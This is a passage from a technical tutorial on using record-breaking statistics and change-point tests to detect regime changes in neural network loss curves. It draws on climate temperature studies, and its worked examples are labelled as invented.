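The original values must be i.i.d., because the test adds its own trend. Franke and colleagues suggest first checking that they are i.i.d. with an ordinary record test. The result can show whether the tail is heavy, but it does not provide an estimate of μ. It also cannot establish a power law, since some distributions with tails that fall off faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential give the same signal.

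One could test for heavy-tailed spikes by measuring a single checkpoint's loss on each of 64 independently drawn mini-batches, adding an upward trend to these losses, and counting the record highs. Successive losses from a training run are a poor input for this test because the network changes between them.

### Which model suits which log

Those checkpoint losses are i.i.d. by construction. Mini-batch losses on a long plateau are close to i.i.d. because most of their variation is mini-batch noise. The 1/n law is a reasonable starting point for both.

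The weights behave more like a random walk. Each training step adds an update to the existing weights, so random shocks can accumulate in the value of a single weight or in the distance of all the weights from their starting point. Both quantities usually drift as well, because training pushes the weights in a consistent direction.

Validation loss lies between the two. Neighbouring losses are correlated, but training tends to correct a random move that makes the loss worse. If it does so quickly compared with the length of the log, the correlation is short-lived. Godrèche and colleagues expect the records of such a series to behave like those of i.i.d. values in the long run. Over short stretches, the records can still cluster as they do in a walk.

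An engineer can get a first indication of whether a series is i.i.d. or a walk by comparing the typical difference between losses one position apart with the typical difference between losses 100 positions apart. In i.i.d. data the two are the same. In a walk without drift, the difference at 100 positions is about 10 times larger if μ = 2 and about 100 times larger if μ = 1. If the series looks like a walk, subtracting each value from the next recovers the individual jumps, which the heavy-tail test can use.

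### Is the noise in training heavy-tailed?

Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, uses a mini-batch to estimate the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each weight. The gradient noise is the difference between this estimate and the gradient for the full training set. In 2019, Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban argued that this noise is closer to a Lévy distribution than to a normal one. If so, the weights would occasionally make long jumps during training.

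In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe the Lévy account as actively debated and report two other explanations for heavy tails. The first is that the size of the noise depends on the current weights, which can create heavy tails without Lévy jumps. The second, which applies to language models, is that a few words in the data are very common and a great many are rare, so the rare words produce unusual gradients.

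Some of the most direct recent evidence for heavy tails comes from Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They trained a GPT-2-style language model with 124 million parameters on web text and measured the gradient noise for randomly chosen weights. At the start of training, extreme values were more common than a normal distribution predicts. The noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, both at the start and after 4,000 of the 10,000 steps.

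This is good evidence that the noise in that model was not normally distributed, but weaker evidence for a particular Lévy index. Yu and colleagues estimated the index with the method from the 2019 paper, so their estimate is not an independent check on that method. Their theory assumes only that the noise may have infinite variance, not that it follows a Lévy distribution. They note that gradient noise is typically less extreme in image models, so a result from a language model may not apply to image models.

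Other papers from 2026 mostly build on the idea of heavy tails. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) describes heavy-tailed gradient noise as a prominent feature of language-model training. Its experiment creates such noise by making the input data heavy-tailed, so heavy-tailed data can be enough to cause it. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) fits a Lévy distribution to the logarithm of the ratio between a weight's values in successive epochs. This ratio is not the size of a jump, and a good fit would not rule out other distributions.

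*Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) models the noise as a steady background with intermittent large jumps, but suppresses jumps beyond a certain size. This cutoff gives the Lévy distribution a finite variance, so the record count of a drifted walk with these jumps eventually follows the μ = 2 regime, even if the walk looks like a Lévy flight over shorter periods.

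The training method can impose its own cutoff. Many engineers clip gradients to limit their size. SignSGD, one of the methods that Yu and colleagues analysed, uses only the sign of a running average of the gradients and moves every weight by the same amount, set by the learning rate. No single step can therefore produce a Lévy jump in the weights, however heavy-tailed the gradient noise is.

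## Why a raw loss curve fails the null, and how to prepare it

A healthy run fails the i.i.d. null because training lowers the loss, and other improving series fail it too. *Record Statistics of Non-Independent and Identically Distributed Random Variables* (Stewart, 2026) counts 14 race records in the 80-year history of the Sydney to Hobart yacht race, where chance alone would produce about five. Gradual improvement is enough to explain the difference, without any turning point in yacht design.

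Before looking for a regime change, an engineer therefore needs to know how many records the gradual improvement produces on its own.

### Giving each position a weight

Imagine that each value in a series is the best of several hidden tries, and that the number of tries grows. Position 1 is the best of one try, position 2 the best of two and position 3 the best of four. If all seven tries come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best of the seven. Four of them belong to position 3, so that position is a record with probability 4/7. In general, if position n has weight a_n, then

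record rate at position n = a_n / (a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n)

If all the weights are equal, the record rate at position n is 1/n, the same as for i.i.d. data. If the weights double at every position, the record rate approaches 1/2. Wergen traces this model to Yang, who used it in 1975 to explain why a growing number of athletes sets more sports records.

The weights don't have to be whole numbers. If a single try scores at most x with probability F(x), the best of a tries scores at most x with probability F(x) to the power a, and that formula works for any positive a. Nevzorov developed this general version, known as the F^α scheme. *Limit theorems for record indicators in threshold F^α-schemes* (He and Borovkov, 2019) explains that the record indicators in this scheme are still independent. The positions of the earlier records carry no information about how good the running best is, so they don't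 help predict the next record.

A computer can therefore still calculate the distribution of the record count one position at a time, using the new record rates in place of 1/n. *Stirling numbers with higher level and records* (Shiha, 2023) also derives the weights from the rates, so any sequence of record rates between 0 and 1 after the first position corresponds to some set of weights.

### From a falling loss to record rates

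Since a lower loss is better, it is easier to work with minus the loss. Let m_n be the trend in minus the loss at position n, and suppose that the noise around it follows a Gumbel distribution with scale β:

F(x) = exp(−e^(−x/β))

This distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28β. Adding the trend m_n replaces x with x − m_n, and the result equals F(x) to the power exp(m_n/β). The falling loss is therefore an F^α scheme with weights

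a_n = exp(m_n/β)

Each time the loss falls by β, the weight grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. One evaluation after the fall is then as likely to have the best loss as about 2.7 evaluations before it combined.

Suppose the loss falls by d at every evaluation. Each weight is then e^(−d/β) times the one after it, so in a long series the weights up to position n add up to about a_n / (1 − e^(−d/β)). The record rate is therefore 1 − e^(−d/β), which is close to d/β if d is much smaller than β. A total fall of D takes D/d evaluations, so while the trend dominates, a run produces about D/β records, or one for every β that the loss falls.

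*Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (Franke, Wergen and Krug, 2010) gives the exact record rate at position n as (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc)), where c is d/β. For c = 0.1, the rate is 15% at position 10, compared with 10% under the i.i.d. null. At position 100 it is still 9.5%, while the i.i.d. rate has fallen to 1%. Even a slow trend shortens the waits between records. For exponential noise with a mean of 1, Stewart calculates that the second record comes at position 3.95 on average with a drift of 0.1 per position, whereas the average is infinite without drift.

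The rule of thumb fails when the loss falls by more than about β between evaluations, because a single evaluation cannot set more than one record. It also fails when the curve is nearly flat, because chance produces most of the records. If the loss steadily rises, as validation loss can when a network overfits, the weights shrink so fast that their sum stays finite. He and Borovkov note that the series then has only a finite number of records.

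### An invented run

For example, suppose the loss at training step t is E + 10·t^(−0.3) plus Gumbel noise with β = 0.02, where E is a constant floor. The engineer evaluates the network every 1,000 steps from the start and counts the records set after step 10,000 through step 100,000.

The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.631 to 0.316 over this stretch. This drop of about 0.32 is 15.7 times β, so the rule of thumb gives roughly 16 records. Adding up the exact record rates gives an expected count of about 15, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The i.i.d. null gives only 2.3. At step 20,000, the record rate is 36%, compared with 5% under the i.i.d. null. At step 100,000, it is 6%, compared with 1%.

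Under the trend-adjusted null, 15 records is an ordinary count and 25 would be surprising. An engineer who used the i.i.d. null instead would calculate that 15 or more records had less than a one in 50 million chance, and might announce a breakthrough in a run where nothing had changed.

The floor E doesn't affect these results, because it doesn't change the order of the losses. The evaluation interval has a modest effect. If the engineer evaluated at every step, with independent noise each time, the same stretch would produce about 19 records, because there would be more opportunities for a low loss by chance. If the curve kept its shape, the trend would contribute more records than chance until about step 18 million.

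### How the shape of the noise changes the count

Gumbel noise makes the algebra exact, but real noise may have another shape. With normal noise, a slow linear trend adds more records. The approximation in Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate*, is

record rate ≈ 1/n + 0.48 × (v/σ) × √(ln(n²/8π))

where v is the improvement per position and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. At position 100, the trend adds 1.17 × v/σ to the record rate. Gumbel noise with the same standard deviation would add only about 0.64 × v/σ. If the noise is really normal, an engineer who assumes Gumbel noise expects too few records and may raise a false alarm.

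Franke and colleagues found that the effect of a slow trend grows with n if the noise has a hard limit, because even a small improvement can push a value beyond any that was possible earlier, but shrinks as n grows if the noise has power-law tails.

Only the tail on the record-setting side matters late in a series. He and Borovkov prove a version of this. If values follow an F^α scheme only above a certain threshold, their records match those of the full scheme from some point on. For a loss, the record-setting side is below the curve, so the engineer should check the noise there rather than rely on a standard deviation that upward spikes may have inflated.

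### Temperature records as a precedent

Climate researchers have tested these ideas on real temperature data. They take one calendar day, such as 5 January, and track its temperature from year to year. In a stable climate, the record rate in year n would be 1/n. Warming adds a slow drift, as training does to a loss.

Redner and Petersen, in *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures*, studied 126 years of data from Philadelphia. In the hundredth year, a stable climate should produce 3.65 record highs across the 365 calendar days. Their simulations of a climate warming by 0.6 °C per century gave 4.74. The count varies from year to year by more than that difference, so they concluded that the 126 years of data were not enough to detect warming from the frequency of records.

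Wergen and Krug had more data, from 187 European stations between 1976 and 2005. On average, maximum temperatures rose by 0.047 °C a year and fluctuated with a standard deviation of 3.4 °C. The series averaged 4.24 record highs and 3.66 record lows, while a stable climate would give 3.98 of each. They attributed about 5 of the 17 record highs that an average station set in 2005 to warming. As a check, they read the series backwards, which turns warming into cooling, and the average number of record highs fell to 3.71.

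Their analysis of 43 stations over a full century is closer to a search for regime changes. In 2005, these stations set about twice as many record highs as expected in a stable climate, while a steady trend fitted to the whole century predicted only 40% more. Wergen and Krug concluded that the assumption of constant warming did not suit this period. Warming had been strongest in the last two decades, so the steady trend underestimated the number of records.

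*Spatio-temporal modeling for record-breaking temperature events in Spain* (2024) notes that most studies find more records than a stable climate would produce. In *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (2025), Fischer, Bador and colleagues put the number of all-time heat records on land between 2016 and 2024 at about 4.1 times the stable-climate figure. The excess varies by region. *Joint space-time modelling for upper daily maximum and minimum temperature record-breaking* (2025) reports that daily minimum temperatures in 2014–2023 set records at up to four times the stable-climate rate in some areas, mainly in Spain's Mediterranean region. Along the Cantabrian coast in the north, records for maximum temperatures were consistent with a stable climate.

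These studies support using record counts for series with a drift, but a loss curve needs a much more accurate trend. In the European data from 1976 to 2005, the yearly drift was only 0.014 standard deviations. In the invented run, the loss falls by about 0.74 standard deviations per evaluation at step 10,000 and 0.04 at step 100,000, roughly 50 and 3 times the European drift. If the fitted curve underestimated the total fall by 10%, the expected count would be about 1.6 records too low.

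### Choosing the evaluations

The engineer should choose the series before looking at its records. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, searching 20 independent metrics for an unusual record count will turn up at least one false alarm 64% of the time. Validation loss is usually the best choice because it has no mini-batch noise from the training data.

Wergen and Krug had about 68,000 temperature series but estimated that only 400 to 500 were effectively independent, because nearby stations and neighbouring days have similar weather. Several metrics from one training run are also correlated, so counting them as independent overstates the evidence.

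The interval between evaluations should be constant. Suppose a flat log has 50 evaluations, 1,000 steps apart, and the engineer then switches to evaluating every 100 steps. Over the next 50,000 steps, luck alone would produce 2.4 records on average, compared with 0.7 at the old interval. Keeping only the evaluations at 1,000-step intervals solves this. If the run crashed and restarted from a checkpoint, the log may cover the same steps twice, and the engineer should keep only one version.

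The evaluation data should also stay the same, because changing the examples during the run can look like a breakthrough. Suppose a flat log with β = 0.02 switches after 50 evaluations to examples on which the loss is 0.05 lower. Each later evaluation then has about 12 times the weight of an earlier one, and the next 50 evaluations produce about 2.5 records on average instead of 0.7. If the new examples were harder by the same amount, the average would fall below 0.1, and a real improvement could go unnoticed.

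### Fitting the loss curve

The next task is to estimate the smooth improvement. The simplest choice is a power law in the number of steps, like the one in the invented run, but it ignores the learning rate. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers usually fit such a law to the final losses of complete runs, after the learning rate has come down. The law therefore gives biased predictions for the middle of a run, when the learning rate is still high.

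A power law fitted to the early part of a single run has the opposite fault. When a planned reduction in the learning rate lowers the loss, the observed values fall further and further below the curve. The residuals then set one record after another, and the test would be detecting the learning rate schedule.

Luo and colleagues use this formula instead:

loss at step t = L₀ + A × (S(t) + S_W)^(−α) − LD(t)

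S(t) is the sum of all the learning rates up to step t, and S_W is the sum during warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero. In the first two terms, progress depends on how far the optimizer has moved in total, not on the number of steps. LD(t) is the further reduction in loss from lowering the learning rate. It depends on the size of each cut in the learning rate and on how much training has followed it, since the benefit arrives gradually.

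The formula has seven parameters. After fitting them to no more than three training runs, the researchers accurately predicted the loss curves of runs with other schedules. They assume that the network sees fresh data at every step and that the learning rate never rises after warm-up. An engineer who uses the formula should therefore leave the warm-up phase out of the record count, and should not rely on the formula for a run that repeats its data many times.

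Two papers from 2026 offer alternatives. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* first fits a law at a constant learning rate, then subtracts a term for later reductions in that rate, each of which takes effect over roughly 250 steps. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* builds on a law with a signal term that shrinks as the cumulative learning rate grows and a noise term that grows with the square of the learning rate. It finds that a law fitted under some methods of controlling weight size also works for another method if the law uses an effective learning rate instead of the nominal one.

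If the engineer has logs from models of other sizes, they can use *Universal scaling law* (2026) to estimate the expected curve largely from those runs. The method relies on the finding that loss curves from different models have the same shape after rescaling. A separate law predicts the final loss, and the shared shape then gives the loss at every earlier point.

That is an advantage because a curve fitted to the run under test can hide a regime change. A very flexible curve will follow a sudden drop and leave ordinary residuals on both sides of it. A curve that is too stiff leaves long stretches of residuals above or below zero, and these produce records where nothing happened. If no other runs are available, the engineer can choose a formula with few parameters before looking at the residuals. Plotting the residuals against step number will then show any remaining bends.

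### Taking residuals

After subtracting the fitted curve, the engineer looks for record lows among the residuals. A record low is a point where the loss is further below the curve than at any earlier evaluation. If the curve is right and the noise stays the same, the nth residual should be a record low with probability close to 1/n.

We can also count records in the raw loss and use the weights to calculate the expected record rates. But the weights depend on the shape of the noise, whereas the 1/n law for residuals holds for any shape. The two methods can disagree about whether an evaluation is a record. While the curve is falling steeply, a loss can be the lowest so far and still lie above the curve, so it is a record in the raw log but not among the residuals.

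The spread of the residuals also needs checking, because a growing spread adds records. For a series of N values with exponential noise whose width grows in proportion to position, Wergen gives a record count that grows as (ln N)² instead of ln N. A shrinking spread reduces the number of records and can hide a real improvement. Dividing each residual by a smooth estimate of the spread at that point corrects both problems, as long as the estimate doesn't follow individual outliers.

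### Autocorrelation and smoothing

Autocorrelation is the correlation between values in the same series that are a fixed distance apart. For 100 independent residuals, the correlation between neighbours should fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases. A larger positive value means low residuals tend to cluster, and so do records. The third of three independent values has a 33.3% chance of being a record. With normal noise and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours that decays geometrically with distance, the chance rises to 36.7%.

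He and Borovkov cite results confirming that records in certain correlated series behave like i.i.d. records in the long run, but a typical log may be too short for this to help.

The usual remedy is thinning, or keeping only every k-th value. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.8 and shrinks by the same factor with each further position, it is about 0.11 between values ten positions apart. Keeping every tenth evaluation would remove most of the correlation, but it would also reduce a log of 100 evaluations to 10. With so few values, only a large change would be detectable.

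The temperature series are already thinned, because the values in each are a year apart. After removing the trend, Wergen and Krug found average correlations between successive years of only about 0.01 in magnitude. Redner and Petersen simulated correlated temperatures on neighbouring days and found that the correlation did not change how often a given calendar day set a record. In the Philadelphia data, however, records tended to fall on consecutive days. Thinning protects the count within each series, but an engineer who pools records from several related series can still see clusters unrelated to a regime change.

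Smoothing can add autocorrelation to a loss curve that had none. Many plotting tools display an exponential moving average, in which each point might combine 90% of the previous average with 10% of the new loss. If the loss drops once and then stays level, the average moves a tenth of the remaining distance to the new level at each point and sets a new record low every time, so a single drop produces a long streak of records.

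Smoothing also reduces the noise without removing the trend. The average just described reduces the standard deviation of independent noise to 23% of its original value, so the ratio of trend to noise more than quadruples. Wergen describes a similar effect in climate data, where monthly averages show far more excess records than daily temperatures. The engineer should export the raw values. If the log contains only averages over blocks of steps, these are usable as long as the blocks do not overlap, but the engineer has to estimate the noise from the averages themselves.

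### Ties from rounding

Rounding creates ties, which do not count as records, so it lowers the record count. For noise with an exponential tail, Wergen gives a long-run record rate of (1 − e^(−Δ))/Δ times the usual 1/n, where Δ is the rounding unit divided by the scale of the noise. With a noise scale of 0.02, rounding to two decimal places removes 21% of records in the long run, while rounding to three removes 2.5%. The effect is strongest if the noise has a hard limit, because no further record can occur once the lowest possible rounded value has appeared.

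American temperature data show how rounding can hide a real effect. The stations reported whole degrees Fahrenheit, and Wergen and Krug calculated that this reduced the expected number of records in 30 years from 3.98 to 3.75. The stations averaged 3.86 record highs, which is below the uncorrected figure but above the corrected one, so there were more record highs than expected.

Counting ties as records overcorrects. When Redner and Petersen did this for Philadelphia, the number of record highs rose from 1,707 to 2,126. The best solution is to recover the unrounded losses. Otherwise, the engineer can break ties at random, which makes every ordering equally likely again if the original values were exchangeable. Repeating this many times shows how much the result depends on the random choices. Subtracting a smooth curve from rounded losses removes the ties and makes the residuals look continuous,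 but they still contain the rounding error.

### Why the residuals still need a simulation

Even with a perfect formula and independent noise, residuals from a fitted curve are not exactly exchangeable, because the curve is fitted to the same losses being tested. For example, a straight line fitted to three evenly spaced losses always leaves residuals in the pattern r, −2r, r. The third residual cannot exceed the first because the two are equal, so its record rate is 0 instead of 1/3.

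The distortion is much smaller in a long series, but it doesn't disappear. If we fit a straight line to 100 evenly spaced losses, the variance of the residuals is about 4% below the noise variance at either end and 1% below it in the middle. A curve with more parameters follows the data more closely and distorts the residuals more.

A simulation can allow for this:

1. Fit the curve and estimate the size, shape and autocorrelation of the noise from the residuals.
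2. Create an artificial log by adding new noise of the same kind to the fitted curve.
3. Apply the same rounding, thinning and other processing as in the real log.
4. Fit the curve again to the artificial log, and count the records among the new residuals.
5. Repeat this thousands of times.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true. To estimate it, the engineer counts the artificial logs with at least as many records as the real one, adds 1, and divides by the number of artificial logs plus 1. If 199 out of 9,999 artificial logs reach the real count, the p-value is 200/10,000, or 2%. The same procedure works for any other statistic calculated from the records.

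The fourth step is essential because, without a new fit, the artificial residuals would lack the distortion that affects the real ones, and the comparison would be unfair. The simulation also lets the engineer keep all the evaluations in a correlated log by drawing the artificial noise in blocks of neighbouring residuals, which preserves most of the short-range correlation.

The p-value still depends on the formula for the curve. If the real loss bends in a way that the formula cannot reproduce, the artificial logs will not contain that bend, and the test will count it as evidence of a change. A practical check is to repeat the whole procedure with a second formula. If the p-value is 1% with one formula and 30% with the other, the apparent excess of records depends on which formula is used.

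## Testing for an excess of records and dating the change

The tests take little work once an engineer has residuals that should behave like i.i.d. values if nothing changed. The simplest test counts the records, and the most elaborate also estimates when the change began. In an invented example, a log of 1,000 residuals has record lows at positions 1, 2, 5, 14, 40, 620, 655, 700, 790 and 910.

### The plain count

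The log has ten records. Chance alone would produce 7.49 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.42, so the count is 1.04 standard deviations above the mean. The exact distribution gives a 20% chance of ten or more records, and the Poisson approximation gives 21%. The excess is not significant at the 5% level, which would require 13 records, because 12 or more occur by chance 5.6% of the time and 13 or more 2.6% of the time.

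Many analysts use a normal approximation, subtracting half a record from the observed count because counts are whole numbers. In simulations from *Record tests to detect non-stationarity in the tails* (Cebrián, Castillo-Mateo and Asín, 2021), this version gave false alarms in 4.3% to 5% of single series, against a target of 5%. It is less accurate for rare outcomes. For example, it gives a probability of 1.9% for 13 or more records in 1,000 values, when the correct figure is 2.6%.

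The plain count gives every record the same weight, although a late record is much stronger evidence than an early one. Cebrián and colleagues therefore derived a weighted count from the likelihood of the record indicators. It gives a record at position t a weight of t²/(t − 1), which is close to t. In the invented log, the weighted count is 3,746, which is 3.9 standard deviations above the expected 1,006 (the standard deviation is 708). Nearly all of it comes from the five late records.

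The normal approximation is less reliable for this statistic, with a false-alarm rate of about 7% instead of 5% for single series. Simulation fixes this. If the series is i.i.d. under the null, you can simulate the test without generating losses. For each position t, draw a 1 with probability 1/t and a 0 otherwise, then calculate the weighted count, and repeat this thousands of times. Residuals from a fitted curve need the fuller simulation, which refits the curve each time.

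### Comparing record highs and record lows

A faster fall in the loss and a growing spread both produce extra record lows, but only a growing spread also produces extra record highs. Foster and Stuart used this difference in 1954 to define two statistics. The number of record highs minus the number of record lows, d, detects a shift in level, and the sum of the two counts, s, detects a change in spread. Reversing the sign of d is convenient for a loss, because improvement then gives a positive value.

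The ten losses tabulated at the start of the report have three record lows after the opening value, at positions 3, 7 and 8, and one record high, at position 2. The lows outnumber the highs by 2, and there are 4 records in total. Under the i.i.d. null, the value at each position t after the first is a record low with probability 1/t and a record high with the same probability, and it cannot be both. The difference therefore has a mean of 0, and its variance and the expected total both equal the sum of 2/t from t = 2 onwards. For ten values that sum is 3.86, which gives the difference a standard deviation of 1.96. The observed difference of 2 and total of 4 are both ordinary under the null.

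Glick reports that when Foster and Stuart applied the idea to real data, they found that record annual rainfalls at Oxford, both high and low, were much rarer than record performances at British athletics championships.

Foster and Stuart also read each series backwards. If a loss is falling, the backward series rises, so it has few record lows and many record highs. They subtract the backward difference from the forward one to get a statistic called D, which uses four kinds of record. Cebrián and colleagues found that combining all four kinds clearly increases power, the probability of detecting a real change. Their combined tests had a power above 80% on a single series of 50 values with a steady drift of 0.05 standard deviations per value.

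In the printed discussion of the 1954 paper, Van Dantzig and Hemelrijk (1954, *Comment on the paper*) showed that D is very sensitive to the first and last values, because these greatly affect which others are records. They applied D to the highest sea level of each year at Hoek van Holland from 1864 to 1953. D was 13, which was significant at the 5% level, but the entire result came from two of the 90 values. D fell to 5 without 1953, the highest year, and to 0 when 1864, the lowest, was also left out.

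They warned that the danger is greatest when a new record prompts the investigation. An engineer who runs the test on the day of a new best loss is in that position. It is safer to choose the log's end point in advance, for example the planned end of the run.

### Castillo-Mateo's change-point test

Neither the record count nor Foster and Stuart's statistics date the change. Castillo-Mateo (2022), in *Distribution-free changepoint detection tests based on the breaking of records*, provides a test that does. It tests the null hypothesis that the record rate is 1/t throughout the series against the alternative that the rate departs from 1/t after an unknown position.

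Let N_t be the number of records up to position t, E_t its expected value and V_t its variance, and let T be the length of the series. The test calculates

B_T(t) = [(N_t − E_t) − (V_t/V_T) × (N_T − E_T)] / √V_T

for every position. The first bracket is the excess of records so far. The second term subtracts the share of the final excess that should have built up by position t if the excess had accumulated evenly, with time measured by variance. What remains is large if the records before t and those after it depart from the null in different ways. The test statistic K_T is the largest absolute value of B_T(t), and the position where it occurs is the estimated change point.

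In the invented log, the maximum is at position 619, just before the late records begin.

| | Up to position 619 | Up to position 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Records (N) | 5 | 10 |
| Expected records (E) | 7.006 | 7.485 |
| Variance (V) | 5.363 | 5.842 |

The record count is 2.006 below its expected value at position 619 and 2.515 above it at the end, and V_619/V_1000 is 0.918. The numerator is therefore −2.006 − 0.918 × 2.515 = −4.315. Dividing by √5.842 = 2.417 gives −1.785, so K_T is about 1.79. The negative sign means that the excess came late, whereas a positive sign would mean that records came early and then became rare.

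To turn K_T into a p-value, Castillo-Mateo plots the running excess, divided by √V_T, against the share of variance accumulated so far. Under the null, the plot for a very long series behaves like Brownian motion, the continuous limit of a random walk. Subtracting the straight line from the plot's start to its end makes it begin and finish at zero, giving a Brownian bridge. The greatest distance of a Brownian bridge from zero follows the Kolmogorov distribution, and for large x the probability that this distance is at least x is close to 2e^(−2x²). The 5% threshold is about 1.36. A value of 1.785 gives a p-value of about 0.0034, or roughly 1 in 300.

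So the log has an ordinary number of records, but their timing is very unusual. If the engineer had named position 620 in advance, the evidence would be stronger, because the chance of five or more records from there to the end is about 1 in 7,000. K_T is less extreme because it accounts for the search over every possible date.

### Why the p-value needs a simulation

The Kolmogorov distribution is the limiting distribution for series with many records, which no realistic log has. The result also depends heavily on individual records. Without the one at position 910, K_T would fall to 1.41 and the p-value would rise to 3.9%.

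Castillo-Mateo checked the formula on 10,000 simulated series of each size. For single series of 50, 100 and 500 values, the test gave false alarms 4.0%, 4.3% and 4.8% of the time at the 5% level, so it was slightly conservative. At the 1% level, false alarms were slightly too frequent, at 1.1% to 1.2%. With 12 or 36 parallel series, the false-alarm rate was about 3% at the 5% level.

The error can be very large when the p-value is very small. Castillo-Mateo and colleagues report K_T = 3.74 for 70 years of annual mean temperatures at Zaragoza, with a change in 1988 and a p-value of 1.4 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 700 billion. That K_T corresponds to nine records in the 32 years after 1988. Chance alone would produce at least that many in those years in about one of every 200 million series, and most of those series would also have a K_T at least this large. The true p-value must therefore be thousands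 of times the published one. The evidence of a change in the climate is still overwhelming, but the published p-value is too inaccurate to quote.

### Giving late records more weight

V_t grows roughly with the logarithm of t, so most of the variance accumulates early. In a series of 1,000 values, half of the variance accumulates by position 53, and the last 500 positions contribute 12%. B_T(t) can vary little near the end, so the unweighted test is best at finding early changes.

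Castillo-Mateo tried two sets of weights. The first, t/√(t − 1), makes every position contribute the same variance. It is most powerful for changes near the middle of a series and was never far from the best in the simulations. The second, which is linear (t − 1), is most powerful for late changes, but it placed most estimated change points in the second half of the series, regardless of where the real change was.

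The Kolmogorov limit does not hold for either set of weights. With linear weights and 1,000 positions, a single record at position 900 adds 899 to a total whose standard deviation is about 700. When one record can add more than the standard deviation of the total, the total stays skewed however long the series is, and the normal approximation behind the limit fails.

The Kolmogorov formula gives far too small a p-value for the invented log. With equal-variance weights, K_T is 2.79, for which the formula gives about 1 in 3 million. But about one series in 7,000 would have five or more records after position 619 by chance alone, and a fair share of those would have a statistic this large. The weighted tests therefore always need simulated p-values.

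### What the tests can detect

Castillo-Mateo measured the power of the tests on series of 100 normally distributed values, with a drift that began partway through. The table lists drifts, in units of the original standard deviation, for which the best-suited tests had a power of at least 85%.

| What drifts | Drift starts after | Parallel series | Drift per position | Effect by position 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
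| Level | 25 | 1 | 0.05 | shift of 3.75 |
| Level | 25 | 12 | 0.02 | shift of 1.5 |
| Level | 25 | 36 | 0.01 | shift of 0.75 |
| Level | 50 | 1 | 0.10 | shift of 5 |
| Level | 50 | 12 | 0.03 | shift of 1.5 |
| Spread | 25 | 1 | 0.04 | 4 times as wide |
| Spread | 25 | 12 | 0.01 | 1.75 times as wide |
| Spread | 50 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.5 times as wide |
| Spread | 50 | 12 | 0.01 | 1.5 times as wide |

The tests reliably detect a change in a single series only if it is very large. A shift of 3.75 standard deviations would be obvious on a plot. With 12 series, the tests can find changes that are harder to see.

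Record lows are also poor evidence that a run has got worse. If the residuals drift upwards, the strongest possible sign is the absence of new record lows, which often happens by chance. In the simulations, a drift away from new records was hardly detectable without many parallel series. Counting record highs is a better way to check for deterioration.

In preliminary simulations, Castillo-Mateo found that the tests also performed poorly when the mean jumped once and then stayed at its new level. Unlike a drift, which keeps producing records, a jump produces only a few. If the noise has a Gumbel distribution and the loss drops by one standard deviation halfway through 100 values, the expected number of records in the second half rises from 0.7 to 1.5. Even if the drop is so large that the old and new values never overlap, the second half only behaves like a new series, with 4.5 records on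 average.

The estimated date tends to be late. The unweighted maximum in a series with a late excess always falls just before a record, and the first record after a change may take a while. Castillo-Mateo suggests reading the date as the time from which there is evidence that the record rate has changed, which may be well after the underlying process changed.

### The Madrid temperatures

Castillo-Mateo compared the record tests with Pettitt's test using Madrid temperatures from 1940 to 2019. Pettitt's test uses the rank of every value. For each possible date, it measures how consistently the later values exceed the earlier ones, then picks the date with the clearest separation.

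| Series | Record test, unweighted | p-value | Pettitt's test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of each year | 1990 | 0.003 | 1977 | 0.0000009 |
| Annual mean | 1994 | 0.003 | 1980 | 0.0000000008 |
| 58 daily series | 1977 | 0.0003 | not applied | |

In the two annual series, the record test dates the change 13 and 14 years later than Pettitt's test does. With linear weights, it dates the change in the annual mean to 2008, 28 years after Pettitt's date. The third series consists of 58 calendar days, chosen far enough apart for their temperatures to be uncorrelated. With these days pooled, the record test dates the change to 1977.

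The comparison shows how much delay to expect in a date estimated from a single series. It doesn't prove that 1977 is correct, because nobody knows the true date and warming was gradual. If an engineer uses a record test to find which edit to the training code caused an improvement, the estimated date could easily point to a later edit.

### When to use all the data instead

A record test uses only the positions of ten of the invented log's 1,000 residuals, so a method that uses every value is usually better for detecting an ordinary shift in the average. Castillo-Mateo and colleagues report that the Mann–Kendall test, which compares every pair of values, is more powerful than record tests for detecting a steady trend with normal noise.

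A record test can have more power than the Mann–Kendall test if the noise has a hard limit or a light tail. Cebrián and colleagues simulated one setting where the noise had a sharp lower limit and a longer upper tail. With four series of 50 values and a drift of only 0.005 standard deviations per value, their best record test had a power above 90%, and the Mann–Kendall test had less. A loss with occasional upward spikes and a sharp lower limit has noise of roughly this shape, and its record lows occur on the side with the limit.

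In preliminary simulations, Castillo-Mateo found that record tests also outperformed Pettitt's test when only the most extreme values drifted and the rest stayed the same. The equivalent in a search for better training code would be a growing number of exceptionally good candidates among many average ones.

Record tests also need few assumptions. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that two standard methods, CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, require strong assumptions about the distribution before and after the change. Unlike record tests, many CUSUM methods also need a finite variance.

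Finally, the records may be the only part of the log that survives. Foster and Stuart's sum and difference, the counts and K_T depend only on the positions of the records and the length of the series. The R package RecordTest can rebuild a usable series from those positions, and its functions N.test, foster.test and change.point carry out the tests described here. N.test and change.point look for record highs by default, so the user has to switch them to record lows for a loss.

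All these record tests allow for at most one change. An engineer could split the log at the estimated date and test each part, but Castillo-Mateo warns that the parts may contain too few records to detect a change.

### Pooling runs with different seeds

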